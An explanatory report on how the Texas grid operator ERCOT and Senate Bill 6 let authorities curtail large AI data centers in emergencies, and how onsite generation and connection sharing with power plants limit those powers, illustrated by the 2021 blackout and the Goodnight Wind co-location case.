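# Grid operators' powers to cut off large data centers, and how onsite generation weakens them

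## What does it mean for a grid operator to cut off a data center?

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store data and run software. The largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence systems, and a single site can use as much electricity as a city. Most draw on a regional grid, and in an emergency the grid operator, which balances electricity supply and demand, can order customers off it. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, explicitly applies this authority to new data centers and other very large sites. Some writers on AI risk suggest that an outside authority could stop a data center's computing by cutting its electricity. Whether this would work depends on who can order the cutoff, when they may do so, and how much electricity the site can generate itself.

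Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which covers the computers but not cooling and other overheads (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, September 2026). Record demand on the main Texas grid was 85,508 MW, reached in August 2023, according to Gravois (2025) in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*. A site the size of Colossus 2 on that grid would account for a little over 1% of the record.

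### Why operators disconnect anyone

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers consume at every moment. In North America the generators turn in step, at a speed that makes the current alternate 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds supply, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When demand suddenly drops, they speed up.

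Both effects appear within seconds. At 1:18 a.m. on February 15, 2021, a Texas generator producing 133 MW shut down, and the frequency of the whole grid fell from 59.955 to 59.924 Hz, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. In December 2022, faults on power lines in West Texas knocked out about 1,560 MW of demand, and the frequency rose to 60.235 Hz, according to Gravois.

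These movements are large relative to the normal band, which runs only from 59.95 to 60.05 Hz. Running too slowly can damage a turbine, so owners install relays (automatic switches) that disconnect a generator if the frequency stays low. ERCOT's August 2026 operating guide (ERCOT, 2026) sets minimum waiting times for most of these relays: nine minutes once the frequency is at 59.4 Hz or below, 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz, and two seconds at 58.0 Hz. At 57.5 Hz they may act at once. Each generator that disconnects deepens the shortage and lowers the frequency further, which can trigger the relays on other generators and eventually black out the entire grid. If operators cannot raise supply in time, they reduce demand by cutting off some customers so that the rest can keep power.

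### Who does what

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid for most of the state. It balances supply and demand but owns no power lines. Its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), writes rules and approves changes to ERCOT's own rulebook. The PUCT's rule *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch* (2024) requires ERCOT to direct "non-discriminatory" load shedding in emergencies. The industry uses "load" to mean both demand and the customers who create it.

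ERCOT gives the order to cut off customers, and the utility, which owns the wires and breakers, carries it out and decides which circuits lose power. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) authorizes control-room staff to direct the physical operation of circuit breakers and load-shedding equipment across the grid. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2004* (2025) allows the person on duty to order customers cut off without a superior's permission.

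So an ordinary emergency order specifies how much power to cut, and the utilities choose which customers to disconnect. There are exceptions. For example, under the operating guide, ERCOT may order a particular large computing site to disconnect if the site has mishandled a frequency disturbance and its continued operation poses an imminent risk to the grid.

The customer can also reduce its own use. *Curtailment* is any ordered or agreed cut in what a customer draws from the grid. *Demand response* is voluntary curtailment, usually paid. ERCOT's *Leveraging load flexibility for grid reliability* (2026) describes one such scheme, Emergency Response Service, in which customers contract to respond within either 10 or 30 minutes. Other customers sell ERCOT a faster response by installing a relay that automatically cuts their consumption when the grid's frequency falls to about 59.7 Hz.

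*Firm load* is the demand of customers who have made no such agreement and expect uninterrupted power. They can lose power in two ways. In automatic under-frequency load shedding, relays open breakers without any human decision. ERCOT requires utilities to keep at least 25% of the grid's demand on such relays, with the first 5% dropping at 59.3 Hz and the full 25% by 58.5 Hz, each step in under a second. In manual firm load shed, which is slower, a person in a control room orders the cut. Operators generally prefer manual shedding when the frequency is falling gradually, and rely on the relays when it collapses suddenly.

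Energy emergency alerts set the order of these measures. The main trigger is the level of the grid's quick reserve, the capacity that can respond almost at once when frequency falls. The steps below roughly follow ERCOT's shift supervisor's manual, in force since September 1, 2026 (ERCOT, 2026), and the emergency chapter of its operating guide (ERCOT, 2025).

| Stage | Quick reserve | What ERCOT can do |
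|---|---|---|
| Before an alert | Below 3,000 MW | Call on contracted demand response; appeal to the public to save power |
| Level 1 | Below 2,500 MW | Start available generators; import power; call on any contracted demand response still unused |
| Level 2 | Below 2,000 MW | Interrupt large customers that sell reserves; have utilities lower the voltage; order certain sites that share a connection with a power plant to cut their draw |
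| Level 3 | Below 1,500 MW | Order firm load shed |

ERCOT moves up a level when it expects no recovery above the threshold within 30 minutes. It can also skip levels, and it must go straight to level 3 if the frequency settles below 59.5 Hz, even briefly.

### From the control room to the breaker

Suppose the reserve has dropped below 1,500 MW and isn't expected to improve in the next half hour. The shift supervisor checks that the paid reductions are already in use, then declares level 3. An operator at the transmission desk calls the utilities' control rooms on a hotline and reads a scripted instruction to shed firm load, which specifies whether the summer or winter table applies. The operator listens for a correct repeat-back and acknowledges it, since a misheard number could black out too much or too little of the state.

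The table lists each utility's share of the cut, which ERCOT calculates from the utility's share of demand at the seasonal peak. ERCOT orders utilities to cut load in blocks of 100 MW. If it orders a cut of 1,000 MW, a utility that served a fifth of peak demand must cut 200 MW.

A dispatcher at the utility has a list of feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to a cluster of customers. Utilities try to keep feeders that serve hospitals, police stations or waterworks off this list. The dispatcher picks enough feeders from the list to cut 200 MW of demand and sends a remote command to open their breakers. Everything downstream of those breakers loses grid power. The utility must finish within 30 minutes where it has remote control, and within an hour where it doesn't.

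The dispatcher then tries to rotate the outages by restoring one feeder and opening another. *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*, an article from the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation, gives a target of 15 to 30 minutes for each turn. The total amount of load shed stays the same until ERCOT calls again. Under its procedures, ERCOT begins restoring firm load only after the reserve has held at 1,500 MW or more for 15 minutes.

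### The blackout of February 2021

Texas used nearly all of these measures in one night. A winter storm had frozen power plants and gas wells, and for more than two days an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was unavailable, nearly half its record winter demand. The inquiry by FERC and NERC gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the early hours of February 15.

ERCOT declared level 3 at 1:20 a.m. (the reserve thresholds were slightly lower then) and ordered 1,000 MW of demand cut off. Generators kept failing, so it ordered another 1,000 MW cut at 1:45 and 3,000 MW at 1:50. A minute later the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started the nine-minute timers on generators producing about 17,000 MW. If the timers had run out, the whole grid might have gone down. The frequency reached its low of 59.304 Hz at 1:54, so close to the first automatic step that some relays acted anyway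 and dropped about 276 MW. At 1:55 ERCOT ordered another 3,500 MW cut, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after four minutes and 23 seconds below it. Another order at 2:00 brought the total to 10,500 MW.

By that evening the total had reached 20,000 MW, and utilities could no longer rotate the outages. They had to keep critical circuits on and reserve others for the automatic relays, which left too few to alternate between. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages. For Harris County, which contains Houston, the federal log *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021) lists 4,966 MW of firm load shed and 1.39 million customers affected, or about 3.6 kilowatts per customer. At that rate, cutting off one site with the demand of Colossus 2 would have spared roughly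 265,000 customers.

Travis Kavulla, a vice president of the power company NRG, told the trade publication Utility Dive that industrial sites kept running while millions of nearby homes had no power. He was welcoming Senate Bill 6, which analysts in the same article expected to help companies like NRG, so he had a stake in the issue. But his account fits the way the utilities' plans worked, which was to cut the feeders that supply homes and shops. A very large site usually takes its power directly from the high-voltage lines through its own substation, so cutting neighborhood feeders doesn't disconnect it.

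The cuts did not divide neatly between homes and industry. At 1:11 a.m., before cutting any firm load, ERCOT called on large customers with paid contracts and got about 423 MW from them. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed had no protection from manual load shedding. Some lost power, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants when Texas was already short of generation. Whether a business stayed on seems to have depended on its circuit and its paperwork more than on any judgment that factories mattered more than homes.

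### Leaving the grid and stopping the computers

When a grid operator opens the breaker to a data center, the machines inside can keep running on batteries or onsite generators, whereas a fridge in an ordinary household would stop.

Electricity enters a data center at the point of interconnection, where a breaker can separate the site's wiring from the grid. Transformers lower the voltage, and the current then usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with control electronics, before reaching the computers. Backup generators, most often diesel, are also on the data center's side of the breaker. If grid power stops, the batteries take over without a gap and run the computers for some minutes while the generators start. Switches then move the load to the generators, which can run as long as they have fuel.

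If a data center is drawing 300 MW when ERCOT needs 300 MW of relief, its operators could shut the computers down, or they could keep every computer running and switch the whole site to its own generators. The two look identical at the point of interconnection, where demand falls by 300 MW either way. Both help the frequency equally, so a grid operator trying to prevent a blackout has no reason to prefer one to the other.

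At alert level 2, ERCOT instructs certain sites that share a connection with a power plant to reduce their consumption or switch to backup generation. ERCOT accepts either response, and its measurements can't distinguish between them. Gravois lists 24 occasions between late 2023 and early 2025 when large electronic loads, all of them cryptocurrency mines, abruptly cut their draw after a fault on the lines, without being ordered to. The figures give megawatts at the connection before and after each fault, which aren't enough to tell whether a given machine stopped or switched to another source of power.

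A site can therefore stop drawing power from the grid while its computers keep running. To stop the computing, an authority would also have to shut off the batteries and generators on the customer's side of the breaker, along with any larger power plant there.

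## What can Texas order large data centers to do in a grid emergency?

Texas set out its emergency powers over large data centers in Senate Bill 6, which the legislature passed in May 2025. The Senate vote was unanimous and the House vote was 103 to 25, margins large enough for the law to take effect before September. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists four aims, including protecting households from outages by making very large customers bear a share of any load shedding.

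Three provisions in the final text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* deal with emergencies. Section 37.0561(e) of the state's Utilities Code lets ERCOT have a site run its backup generators or cut its demand (the backup order). Section 39.170(a) makes utilities prepare a way to cut off a new high-voltage customer during firm load shed (the curtailment protocol). Section 39.170(b) creates a service through which ERCOT pays large sites to reduce demand when it expects an emergency (the paid service).

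| | Backup order | Curtailment protocol | Paid service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | ERCOT has used up its market services, except those that respond to frequency | Firm load shed | An anticipated emergency |
| Who acts | ERCOT directs the utility, which instructs the site | ERCOT orders load shed; the utility curtails the site | ERCOT calls on sites it has contracts with |
| Notice | "Reasonable" | No set period; the utility confers with the site where feasible | At least 24 hours |
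| Payment to the site | None specified | None specified | Price set by competition |
| Sites covered | New or expanded connections above 75 MW, with enough backup | Customers at transmission voltage, connected after December 31, 2025 | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW |
| Main exemptions | Older sites that don't expand | Older sites; some critical industrial and gas facilities | Sites that respond to power prices or sell another reliability service |

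The PUCT may lower the 75 MW threshold for the backup order if it finds that necessary, but cannot raise it. All three provisions apply only on ERCOT's grid, which carries about 90% of the state's demand.

### Running on backup generators

ERCOT must set a threshold at which it can warn sites with backup generators that an order may follow. This threshold can fall before or during an energy emergency alert. The law requires the notice to be "reasonable" but doesn't specify a number of minutes.

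ERCOT must then use the services it can buy, such as contracted demand response. It may hold back the services that respond to frequency, which it would need if a large power plant suddenly failed. After that, it can direct the utility to require the site to "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load".

This order can come before any household loses power, since ERCOT normally exhausts its market services before it sheds firm load. The law counts the order as firm load shed only for calculating prices. Taking a large site off the grid lowers demand, which would lower the wholesale price during a shortage, so ERCOT has to adjust the price for the missing demand. The site isn't paid through this adjustment, but it avoids buying expensive power while it runs on its own.

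For this purpose, backup facilities are generators that cannot export energy to the transmission grid and that together can serve at least 50% of the site's demand. The definition excludes 140 MW of diesel generators at a 300 MW data center, because they can serve less than half its demand. It also excludes gas turbines that can power the whole site if they can also send power to the grid. A site could therefore be able to run without the grid and still escape the backup order. Section 39.169 has separate conditions for new sites that share a connection with an existing power plant.

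A 300 MW site with exactly 150 MW of diesel generators could move half its load onto them. Its draw from the grid would fall to 150 MW and every computer would keep running. The law sets no minimum reduction in megawatts, so running the backup appears to satisfy the order.

The wording leaves some doubt about who chooses between running generators and curtailing. The natural reading is that the site chooses, since the utility has to require one or the other and ERCOT gets the same relief either way.

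Environmental law could force a site to curtail rather than run its backup generators. The backup order doesn't authorize a site to break emissions limits, and air permits commonly cap the hours that a diesel generator may run each year. If a site had used up its hours and its permit made no exception for the emergency, it would legally have to curtail, and its computers would have to stop unless it had another source of power.

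Each covered site must describe its backup generators to its utility, which passes the information to ERCOT. Over time, this should give ERCOT a list of the new sites that could keep computing for a while after losing grid power. The public may never see much of this list, because Senate Bill 6 makes customer-specific information confidential when ERCOT obtains it from utilities to check compliance with the connection standards.

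### Cutting off a site during firm load shed

Utilities cut power to neighborhood feeders in February 2021, but doing so doesn't cut off the largest sites. So that these sites can be curtailed too, the PUCT must require ERCOT to ensure that each utility serving a customer at transmission voltage (directly from the high-voltage network) has a protocol for curtailing that customer during firm load shed. The protocol must include installing "any necessary equipment or technology" before the customer connects.

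This applies to cooperatives and city-owned utilities as well as investor-owned ones. Most of the chapter containing section 39.170 doesn't cover cooperatives and city utilities, but Senate Bill 6 adds the section to a list of exceptions, so a developer can't avoid the protocol by building in a cooperative's territory.

A utility's other customers have a stake in whether it can curtail a large data center, because ERCOT divides load shedding among utilities by their share of peak demand. Suppose peak demand on the grid is 80,000 MW and one utility serves 8,000 MW of it, or 10%. If ERCOT orders a cut of 10,000 MW, the utility has to shed 1,000 MW. Then a 1,000 MW data center opens in its territory. The utility now serves 9,000 of 81,000 MW, so its share rises to 11.1% and its part of the same cut to 1,111 MW. The data center could supply most of that cut if the utility can curtail it. Otherwise,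 the homes and shops on the utility's feeders have to give up an extra 111 MW.

ERCOT's rule-making committees were already working on the same accounting problem. Two months before the bill passed, ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2025) described a proposed category, Early Curtailment Load, for sites that register as able to curtail early. ERCOT would count these sites differently from other demand in the load-shed tables.

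The curtailment protocol is the utility's duty, and whether a customer is covered depends on the voltage of its connection and the date it connected. Many summaries wrongly describe the protocol as a duty on data centers of 75 MW or more. The subsection contains no 75 MW threshold; that figure comes from the provisions on either side of it. A 40 MW factory that connected to the high-voltage network in 2026 would also need a protocol, unless it was exempt.

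Official documents have added to the confusion. The Senate Research Center wrote in its statement of intent that large transmission-level customers must install the equipment, but its section-by-section account in the same document follows the law and puts the protocol on utilities. PUCT attorney Kim Van Winkle (2025) wrote in *Texas Senate Bill 6*, a set of slides for state energy officials, that the subsection applies to "large loads". For AI data centers the difference is small, because the largest sites nearly always connect at transmission voltage.

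The two exemptions are narrow. One covers critical industrial customers, broadly those where losing power would endanger people on the premises, and few data centers seem to qualify. The other covers critical natural gas facilities, some of which lost power during the 2021 load shedding.

### Is it a "kill switch"?

This provision requires a utility to be able to curtail a large data center in an emergency, and to arrange the means before the site gets power. News coverage often calls the provision a "kill switch." The label fits in that respect but is otherwise a poor fit, because anyone near a factory machine can press its kill switch at any time and stop it.

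A utility could install a breaker that its dispatchers open from a control room, but the law doesn't specify a switch. The wording seems to allow a protocol in which the dispatcher telephones the site and its staff reduce demand themselves. Van Winkle's slides refer to "remote curtailment equipment", but the word "remote" does not appear in the subsection.

The law favors cooperation, directing the utility to confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" so that they shed load in a coordinated way. Coordination helps because the grid is easier to balance when a site reduces its demand over several minutes than when demand drops suddenly, as it did in West Texas in 2022.

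The protocol also applies only during firm load shed, which in ERCOT's procedures means the last level of an energy emergency alert. The subsection gives nobody the power to curtail a data center because of what its computers are doing.

Texas requires a way for "the load to be curtailed". A site with enough generators can satisfy this by giving up grid power while its computers keep running.

Much of the underlying authority is older than Senate Bill 6. Texas transmission utilities could already interrupt service in a disturbance to limit damage, as long as they didn't discriminate between customers. The new curtailment protocol should settle in advance which breaker to open and whom to call. In an emergency as fast as the one in February 2021, a legal right to disconnect a large site is little use to a dispatcher who doesn't know those details.

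It isn't always obvious whom to call. Van Winkle lists the difference between a site's owner or operator and its tenant among the lessons from the law's first months. A property company may own the building and hold the utility account while an AI company rents the space and runs the computers. The utility would then send its instructions to the landlord. Van Winkle adds that large customers weren't used to dealing directly with regulators or, in some respects, with grid operators.

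### Paying sites to cut demand

For the paid service, the PUCT must have ERCOT develop a scheme in which customers with demand of at least 75 MW compete to sell reductions for use in an expected emergency. ERCOT must give them at least 24 hours' notice. Once called, a site must stay curtailed until the energy emergency alert ends or ERCOT can safely let it return.

Because the paid service requires a day's notice, it suits a storm or heat wave that forecasters have predicted but can't help when a power plant fails without warning. To have the service in place by the first load-shed order of February 2021, ERCOT would have had to call on the sites a full day earlier, before it knew how many generators the cold would shut down.

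Sites cannot join if they already cut their power use in response to the wholesale price of electricity, or if they take part in another reliability scheme. Otherwise, ERCOT might pay for reductions that sites would have made anyway. This probably excludes many cryptocurrency mines, which tend to shut down when power becomes expensive. AI companies are a better fit, because their computers cost so much that they have little reason to idle them when electricity prices are high.

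A data center may also be able to get paid without idling its computers. The paid service is for "demand reductions," and the law doesn't ban using onsite generators to achieve them, although the rules for the service could. Section 37.0561(e) expressly allows sites with backup generators to take part, so selling reductions doesn't conflict with the backup order. A site with enough diesel might earn money for leaving the grid during a forecast storm while its computers keep running, within the limits of its air permit.

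### Data centers that connected earlier

Both compulsory provisions probably exclude most of the data centers now running in Texas. The curtailment protocol covers only customers that connected after December 31, 2025. The backup order is part of the standards for new or expanded connections, which don't apply to a site that connected before them and never expands.

An older site can become subject to the backup order by expanding, because the threshold depends on total demand at the site. If a 60 MW data center asks for another 20 MW, its total would be 80 MW and the standards would apply. Selling the site doesn't remove the obligation, since the definition of a large load customer includes whoever takes over from the original applicant.

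The curtailment protocol is harder to apply to a campus that grows in stages. Parts of the Stargate site in Abilene, a very large AI data center, were still under construction in August 2026. If a campus like that connected its first buildings in 2025 and its last in 2027, it is unclear whether the later buildings would count as a new load. The subsection refers only to "a load interconnected after December 31, 2025", which could mean the added demand or the site's connection as a whole. A developer would prefer the second reading, which would exempt the later buildings. The first fits the law's purpose better, because otherwise a small connection made in 2025 could exempt a very large site for decades.

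Utilities can still cut off older sites under their general authority to interrupt service in an emergency, and ERCOT can interrupt any site that has sold it the right to do so. City-owned utilities and cooperatives can also impose stricter terms than the state does, and Senate Bill 6 forbids the PUCT to limit that authority. Separately, the PUCT voted 5–0 for rules under which ERCOT could order data centers to disconnect if they fail to stay connected through brief disturbances, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

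### The rules as of December 2026

Senate Bill 6 left much of the detail to the PUCT, which has handled it in separate projects. The furthest along is Project 58481, which covers connection standards for large loads, proposed as section 25.194 of the state's utility rules. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the PUCT adopted the standards on September 18, 2026, after softening parts of its March draft.

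The reported changes concern money and deadlines, and Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) describes the main ones. The PUCT dropped a proposed nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would have cost a 300 MW site $15 million. It kept a flat $100,000 charge for starting a connection study, the lowest amount Senate Bill 6 allows. A customer can also fall up to 24 months behind its schedule for drawing power before its utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT.

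None of that changes the backup order. The law itself requires the standards to make sites disclose their generators, and it authorizes ERCOT to direct the utility. But ERCOT also has to set the threshold for giving notice, and until it does, a site can't know how early in a shortage to expect a warning.

According to Van Winkle's October 2025 slides, the PUCT had not yet decided whether the curtailment protocol needed a rulemaking. The slides listed project numbers for most other parts of the law but none for this one. Starting about eleven weeks later, every new high-voltage customer would need a protocol unless it was exempt. The law did not give utilities a list of approved equipment, a response time, or a minimum share of a site's demand that they must be able to cut. One utility could therefore comply with a remotely controlled breaker and another with little more than a written procedure.

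The paid service has its own PUCT project, number 58482. In October 2025, PUCT staff asked for comments on which decisions the PUCT should make and which it should leave to ERCOT's process for consulting market participants. The connection standards adopted in September 2026 belong to a different project and don't create the service.

Another weak point is that Senate Bill 6 sets no fine for a data center that ignores a backup order or refuses to cooperate with a curtailment protocol. The PUCT can fine companies it regulates under older parts of the Utilities Code, but the new law doesn't clarify whether a data center would count as one. The lack of a clear penalty may not matter much during firm load shed, because a utility that controls the site's breaker can open it. It matters more for the backup order, which can come earlier and depends on the site complying.

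It is uncertain whether any data center has yet lost power under the law. The curtailment protocol probably still covers few sites, because those sites could only start connecting in January 2026. In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections for an audit that ERCOT hoped to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

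### Batch Zero: earlier connection in return for control

ERCOT is also gaining control over some large sites by agreement. Developers have asked for far more power than the grid can deliver. In October 2025, Van Winkle put requests from large loads at 189 gigawatts (GW), nearly 69% of it for data centers. By August 2026, the queue had reached 474 GW, according to DiGangi, about five and a half times the grid's record demand. Much of this will never be built, and some developers file similar requests in several places. Senate Bill 6 now requires them to disclose those duplicates.

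ERCOT used to study each project separately, an approach its officials called "lengthy and repetitive". Under the new process, it studies projects of 75 MW or more together, as Utility Dive reported. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), the PUCT approved the related changes to ERCOT's market rules on June 18, 2026. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) reports that ERCOT expected to tell applicants in August how it had classified their projects and to finish a transmission plan for the first group, called Batch Zero, in fall 2027.

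The curtailable option lets customers avoid some of the wait for new power lines, which can take years. Texas is now trying an approach with customers that it has long used with power plants, which can connect before the grid has room for everything they can produce. If a line reaches its limit, ERCOT's dispatch system reduces the plant's output. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) calls this approach "connect and manage" and credits it with helping Texas add large amounts of generation.

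Suppose a data center requests 500 MW, but the local lines can guarantee only 300 MW until the utility builds another. The site would usually have to wait for the other 200 MW. As a controllable load, it could connect sooner, use the full 500 MW when the lines had room, and drop toward 300 MW when ERCOT's system signaled it to. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2026) classifies such sites in Batch Zero as Provisional Controllable Load Resources and clarifies their ramp-rate requirements, which govern how fast a site's consumption may change.

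This arrangement lets ERCOT limit data centers' demand more often than the emergency provisions do. ERCOT could reduce a site's demand because a power line is congested, even without a statewide shortage. But developers accept the arrangement to connect earlier, and those willing to wait can decline it.

The energy-policy writer Sharma Frank describes the bargain as one in which sites let the grid operator manage them in exchange for earlier connection. ERCOT still studies these sites as if they were firm loads and applies the same rules for bringing them into service. The site also bears the burden when the lines are full. Sharma Frank cautions that ERCOT still had to implement further market changes before it could dispatch and price such customers individually.

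The changes approved in June also add a category called "withdrawal-limited private use networks". A private use network is a site where customers and generators share wiring behind the meter, and the new name suggests a cap on how much power such a site may take from the grid. A data center with its own power plant could stay under such a cap without reducing its computing.

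## What happens in Texas when a data center shares its connection with a power plant?

Some data centers join the grid through a power plant's connection instead of getting their own. The plant can then supply the computers directly, and the meter at the point of interconnection records only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center uses. Texas law calls this a *net metering arrangement*. It appeals to developers mainly because it is faster than getting a separate connection.

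Sharing a connection reduces the supply to the rest of the grid. Suppose a 500 MW gas plant has sold its whole output to the grid, and a 400 MW data center opens beside it. At full power the plant now sends only 100 MW to the grid, so ERCOT has lost 400 MW it used to count on. Section 39.169 of the Utilities Code, another part of Senate Bill 6, is meant to get that capacity back in an emergency.

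In Texas, a power plant and a large customer that wanted to share a connection used to only have to register with ERCOT, according to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co location test case*. In 2022 ERCOT began requiring a transmission study as well, and Senate Bill 6 then added a requirement for PUCT approval.

### Which plants and data centers the law covers

Section 39.169 applies when a new large load, generally one above 75 MW, pairs with a plant that ERCOT had registered as a stand-alone generator as of September 1, 2025. The plant's owner must notify ERCOT before the arrangement begins.

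Two kinds of plant are exempt. The first is a plant whose registration included a large customer at the site when the plant first started up, even if the customer arrived later. The second is a plant in which the customer's parent company held a majority interest on January 1, 2025. An owner who claims either exemption must send documents and a notarized statement to ERCOT.

The section does not apply to plants built after the cutoff date. This makes some sense, because a new gas plant built for a data center does not reduce the existing supply. But it also gives companies that want to keep their computers running through an emergency a reason to build their own plants rather than pair with old ones.

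### The study and the decision

The PUCT's rule for these cases, section 25.205 of Title 16 of the Texas Administrative Code (16 TAC 25.205), appeared on April 10 in the Texas Register (2026), the state's official journal of agency rules. The rule follows the law's timetable. ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposal once it has all the information it needs. The PUCT then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or attach conditions. If the PUCT misses the deadline, the law treats the arrangement as approved, apparently without conditions.

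Vegas, Rickerson and Seely (2025), in *Update on ERCOT Interim Process for Net Metering Arrangement Study Details*, set out how ERCOT planned to do the studies while the PUCT was still writing the rule. There are three parts:

- **Transmission security.** ERCOT starts from the study that the utility has already done for the data center's connection. If the local grid has changed a lot since then, ERCOT can run further checks, including one for hours with no solar power.
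- **Resource adequacy.** ERCOT adds the data center's hourly demand to its forecasts for the next five years and recalculates the reserve margin, the spare capacity left over. It does this for the hour of highest demand and for the hour when demand minus wind and solar output is highest. The calculation assumes that the data center doesn't curtail.
- **Stranded equipment.** ERCOT compares the flow on nearby lines with and without the arrangement and looks for equipment that would fall out of use.

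The adequacy study seems to have little influence on ERCOT's recommendations. In September 2025, before the PUCT had decided any case, Vegas and colleagues wrote that ERCOT would recommend curtailing these data centers ahead of other firm loads.

The law limits participation in the proceeding to the PUCT, ERCOT, the connecting utility and the two parties to the arrangement. A utility can object for "reasonable cause", but the rule requires it to do so within ten days after ERCOT files its results.

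### The conditions

If the PUCT approves an arrangement, it must require any plant that previously offered the grid *dispatchable* capacity (capacity that an operator can call on when needed) to still make at least that much available when ERCOT directs it to, ahead of an expected emergency. In the example of the 500 MW gas plant, ERCOT could demand all 500 MW. The data center would then have to stop using the plant's power, and it couldn't draw 400 MW from the grid instead, because the shared connection would still deliver only 100 MW.

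The PUCT may also require the data center to reduce its demand during certain events, require the plant to make capacity available, or protect other customers from the cost of power lines that the arrangement leaves underused. Under the rule, a line counts as underused if the arrangement is expected to reduce the power the line carries by at least 25%. Developers objected that they wouldn't know this cost until after the PUCT had approved their project. If a condition has no end date, the PUCT must review it at least every five years.

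How early ERCOT calls on a data center depends on how quickly the site can respond. A site that needs 30 or 60 minutes to cut its demand has to start before an energy emergency alert, when ERCOT only expects an emergency, while a site that can do it in five minutes can wait until the alert is under way. Vegas and colleagues expected ERCOT to use the slower sites more often, presumably because some expected emergencies never happen.

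In one example, 12,000 MW of large loads is split evenly between sites that share connections with existing plants and sites with backup generators. ERCOT disconnects these loads in six blocks of 2,000 MW, waiting ten minutes between blocks so that the frequency can recover. The last block drops 50 minutes after the first, and ERCOT sheds ordinary firm load only when all six are off. ERCOT also wants a separate reading of each data center's power use, because a site with 300 MW of generation and 290 MW of computers looks like a small power plant from the grid's side of the meter.

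### The Goodnight Wind case

The first contested test of the law came from Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle, where the developer Crusoe is building an AI campus with Google. Part of the campus is to share a connection with Goodnight Wind, a 265.5 MW wind farm that opened in 2024. The law firm White & Case describes the case in detail in *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers in first net metering* (2026).

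Crusoe and the wind farm filed two applications. The first, Docket 58881, covered a 265 MW data center called Crusoe Load One. The PUCT approved it in April 2026 and required 265.5 MW of curtailment within 30 minutes, which matches the wind farm's capacity. The second, Docket 59220, added the 260 MW Crusoe Load Two behind the same connection. In March 2026, while the second application was pending, Crusoe transferred the data centers to Ensign Infrastructure, a company that seems to exist only for this project.

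ERCOT recommended requiring Load Two to curtail fully within 30 minutes as well. This brought the total to 525.5 MW, nearly twice what the wind farm can produce. Ensign, Crusoe and Goodnight Wind called this double counting. They argued that section 39.169 lets the PUCT make up for the supply the grid loses when a plant starts serving a data center. They said that loss could never exceed 265.5 MW, and the first order had already dealt with it.

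The PUCT sided with ERCOT in July 2026. The table illustrates its reasoning by showing the power that passes through the shared connection at three levels of wind, if both data centers normally run at full power.

| Wind output | Both running | Only Load One curtailed | Both curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265.5 MW | Draws 259.5 MW | Sends out 5.5 MW | Sends out 265.5 MW |
| 100 MW | Draws 425 MW | Draws 160 MW | Sends out 100 MW |
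| 0 MW | Draws 525 MW | Draws 260 MW | Nothing flows |

In a strong wind, curtailing Load One alone would release almost none of the wind farm's power to the grid, because Load Two would absorb 260 MW of it. The full 265.5 MW reaches the grid only if both data centers stop drawing power. The PUCT held that the condition is meant to make the plant's whole capacity available in an emergency, so the condition had to cover both data centers.

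The developers still had a point. Curtailing Load One improves the grid's balance by 265 MW at any wind speed, which is about as much as the wind farm could have supplied. Load Two then affects the balance exactly as a 260 MW data center a few miles away would, and ERCOT wouldn't normally order such a data center off so early unless the data center had enough backup generation. The PUCT's reasoning also doesn't explain the bottom row of the table, where there is no wind and so no capacity to release, yet both data centers would have to leave the grid. Latitude Media reported that Ensign complained about this in its filings.

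ERCOT also had a broader argument that does apply on a calm day. If the duty to curtail couldn't exceed the paired plant's capacity, a developer could put a 1,000 MW data center beside a 50 MW plant and have to give up only 50 MW, leaving most of the demand beyond ERCOT's reach. ERCOT had more than 233 GW of large-load requests pending, so it had reason to worry about the precedent. If it meant that nobody could ever curtail the other 950 MW, it was overstating the danger. Utilities must have a protocol for cutting off new high-voltage customers during firm load shed, although by then ordinary customers may be losing power too.

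### Other objections

Crusoe also argued that 30 minutes was too short because an AI data center needs at least an hour to shut down safely. It said a faster shutdown could cause hardware failures to spread across groups of servers and destroy unfinished work. The PUCT answered that the grid's needs come before the hardware of one data center, and that the developers had voluntarily accepted the risk in exchange for an earlier connection. As a small concession, it said ERCOT should warn the site at least 60 minutes ahead "when practicable", so the site may get no such warning in a sudden emergency.

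Another objection concerned the word "dispatchable". Crusoe argued that the mandatory condition didn't apply to a wind farm, because a wind farm can't generate power on request. This is a reasonable reading of that one sentence in the law, but it may not help much, because the optional conditions don't mention dispatchable capacity. They let the PUCT require a data center to reduce its demand where reliability requires it.

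The other main complaint was that the order bars Load Two from every paid demand response scheme and reserve service that ERCOT or the local utility runs. Ensign said this gave ERCOT a large emergency service for free and wasted some of the best flexible demand in Texas. The PUCT had a good reason not to pay the site for cuts it already has to make. That reason is weaker for non-emergency services that the ban also covers, such as a fast response to a small dip in frequency.

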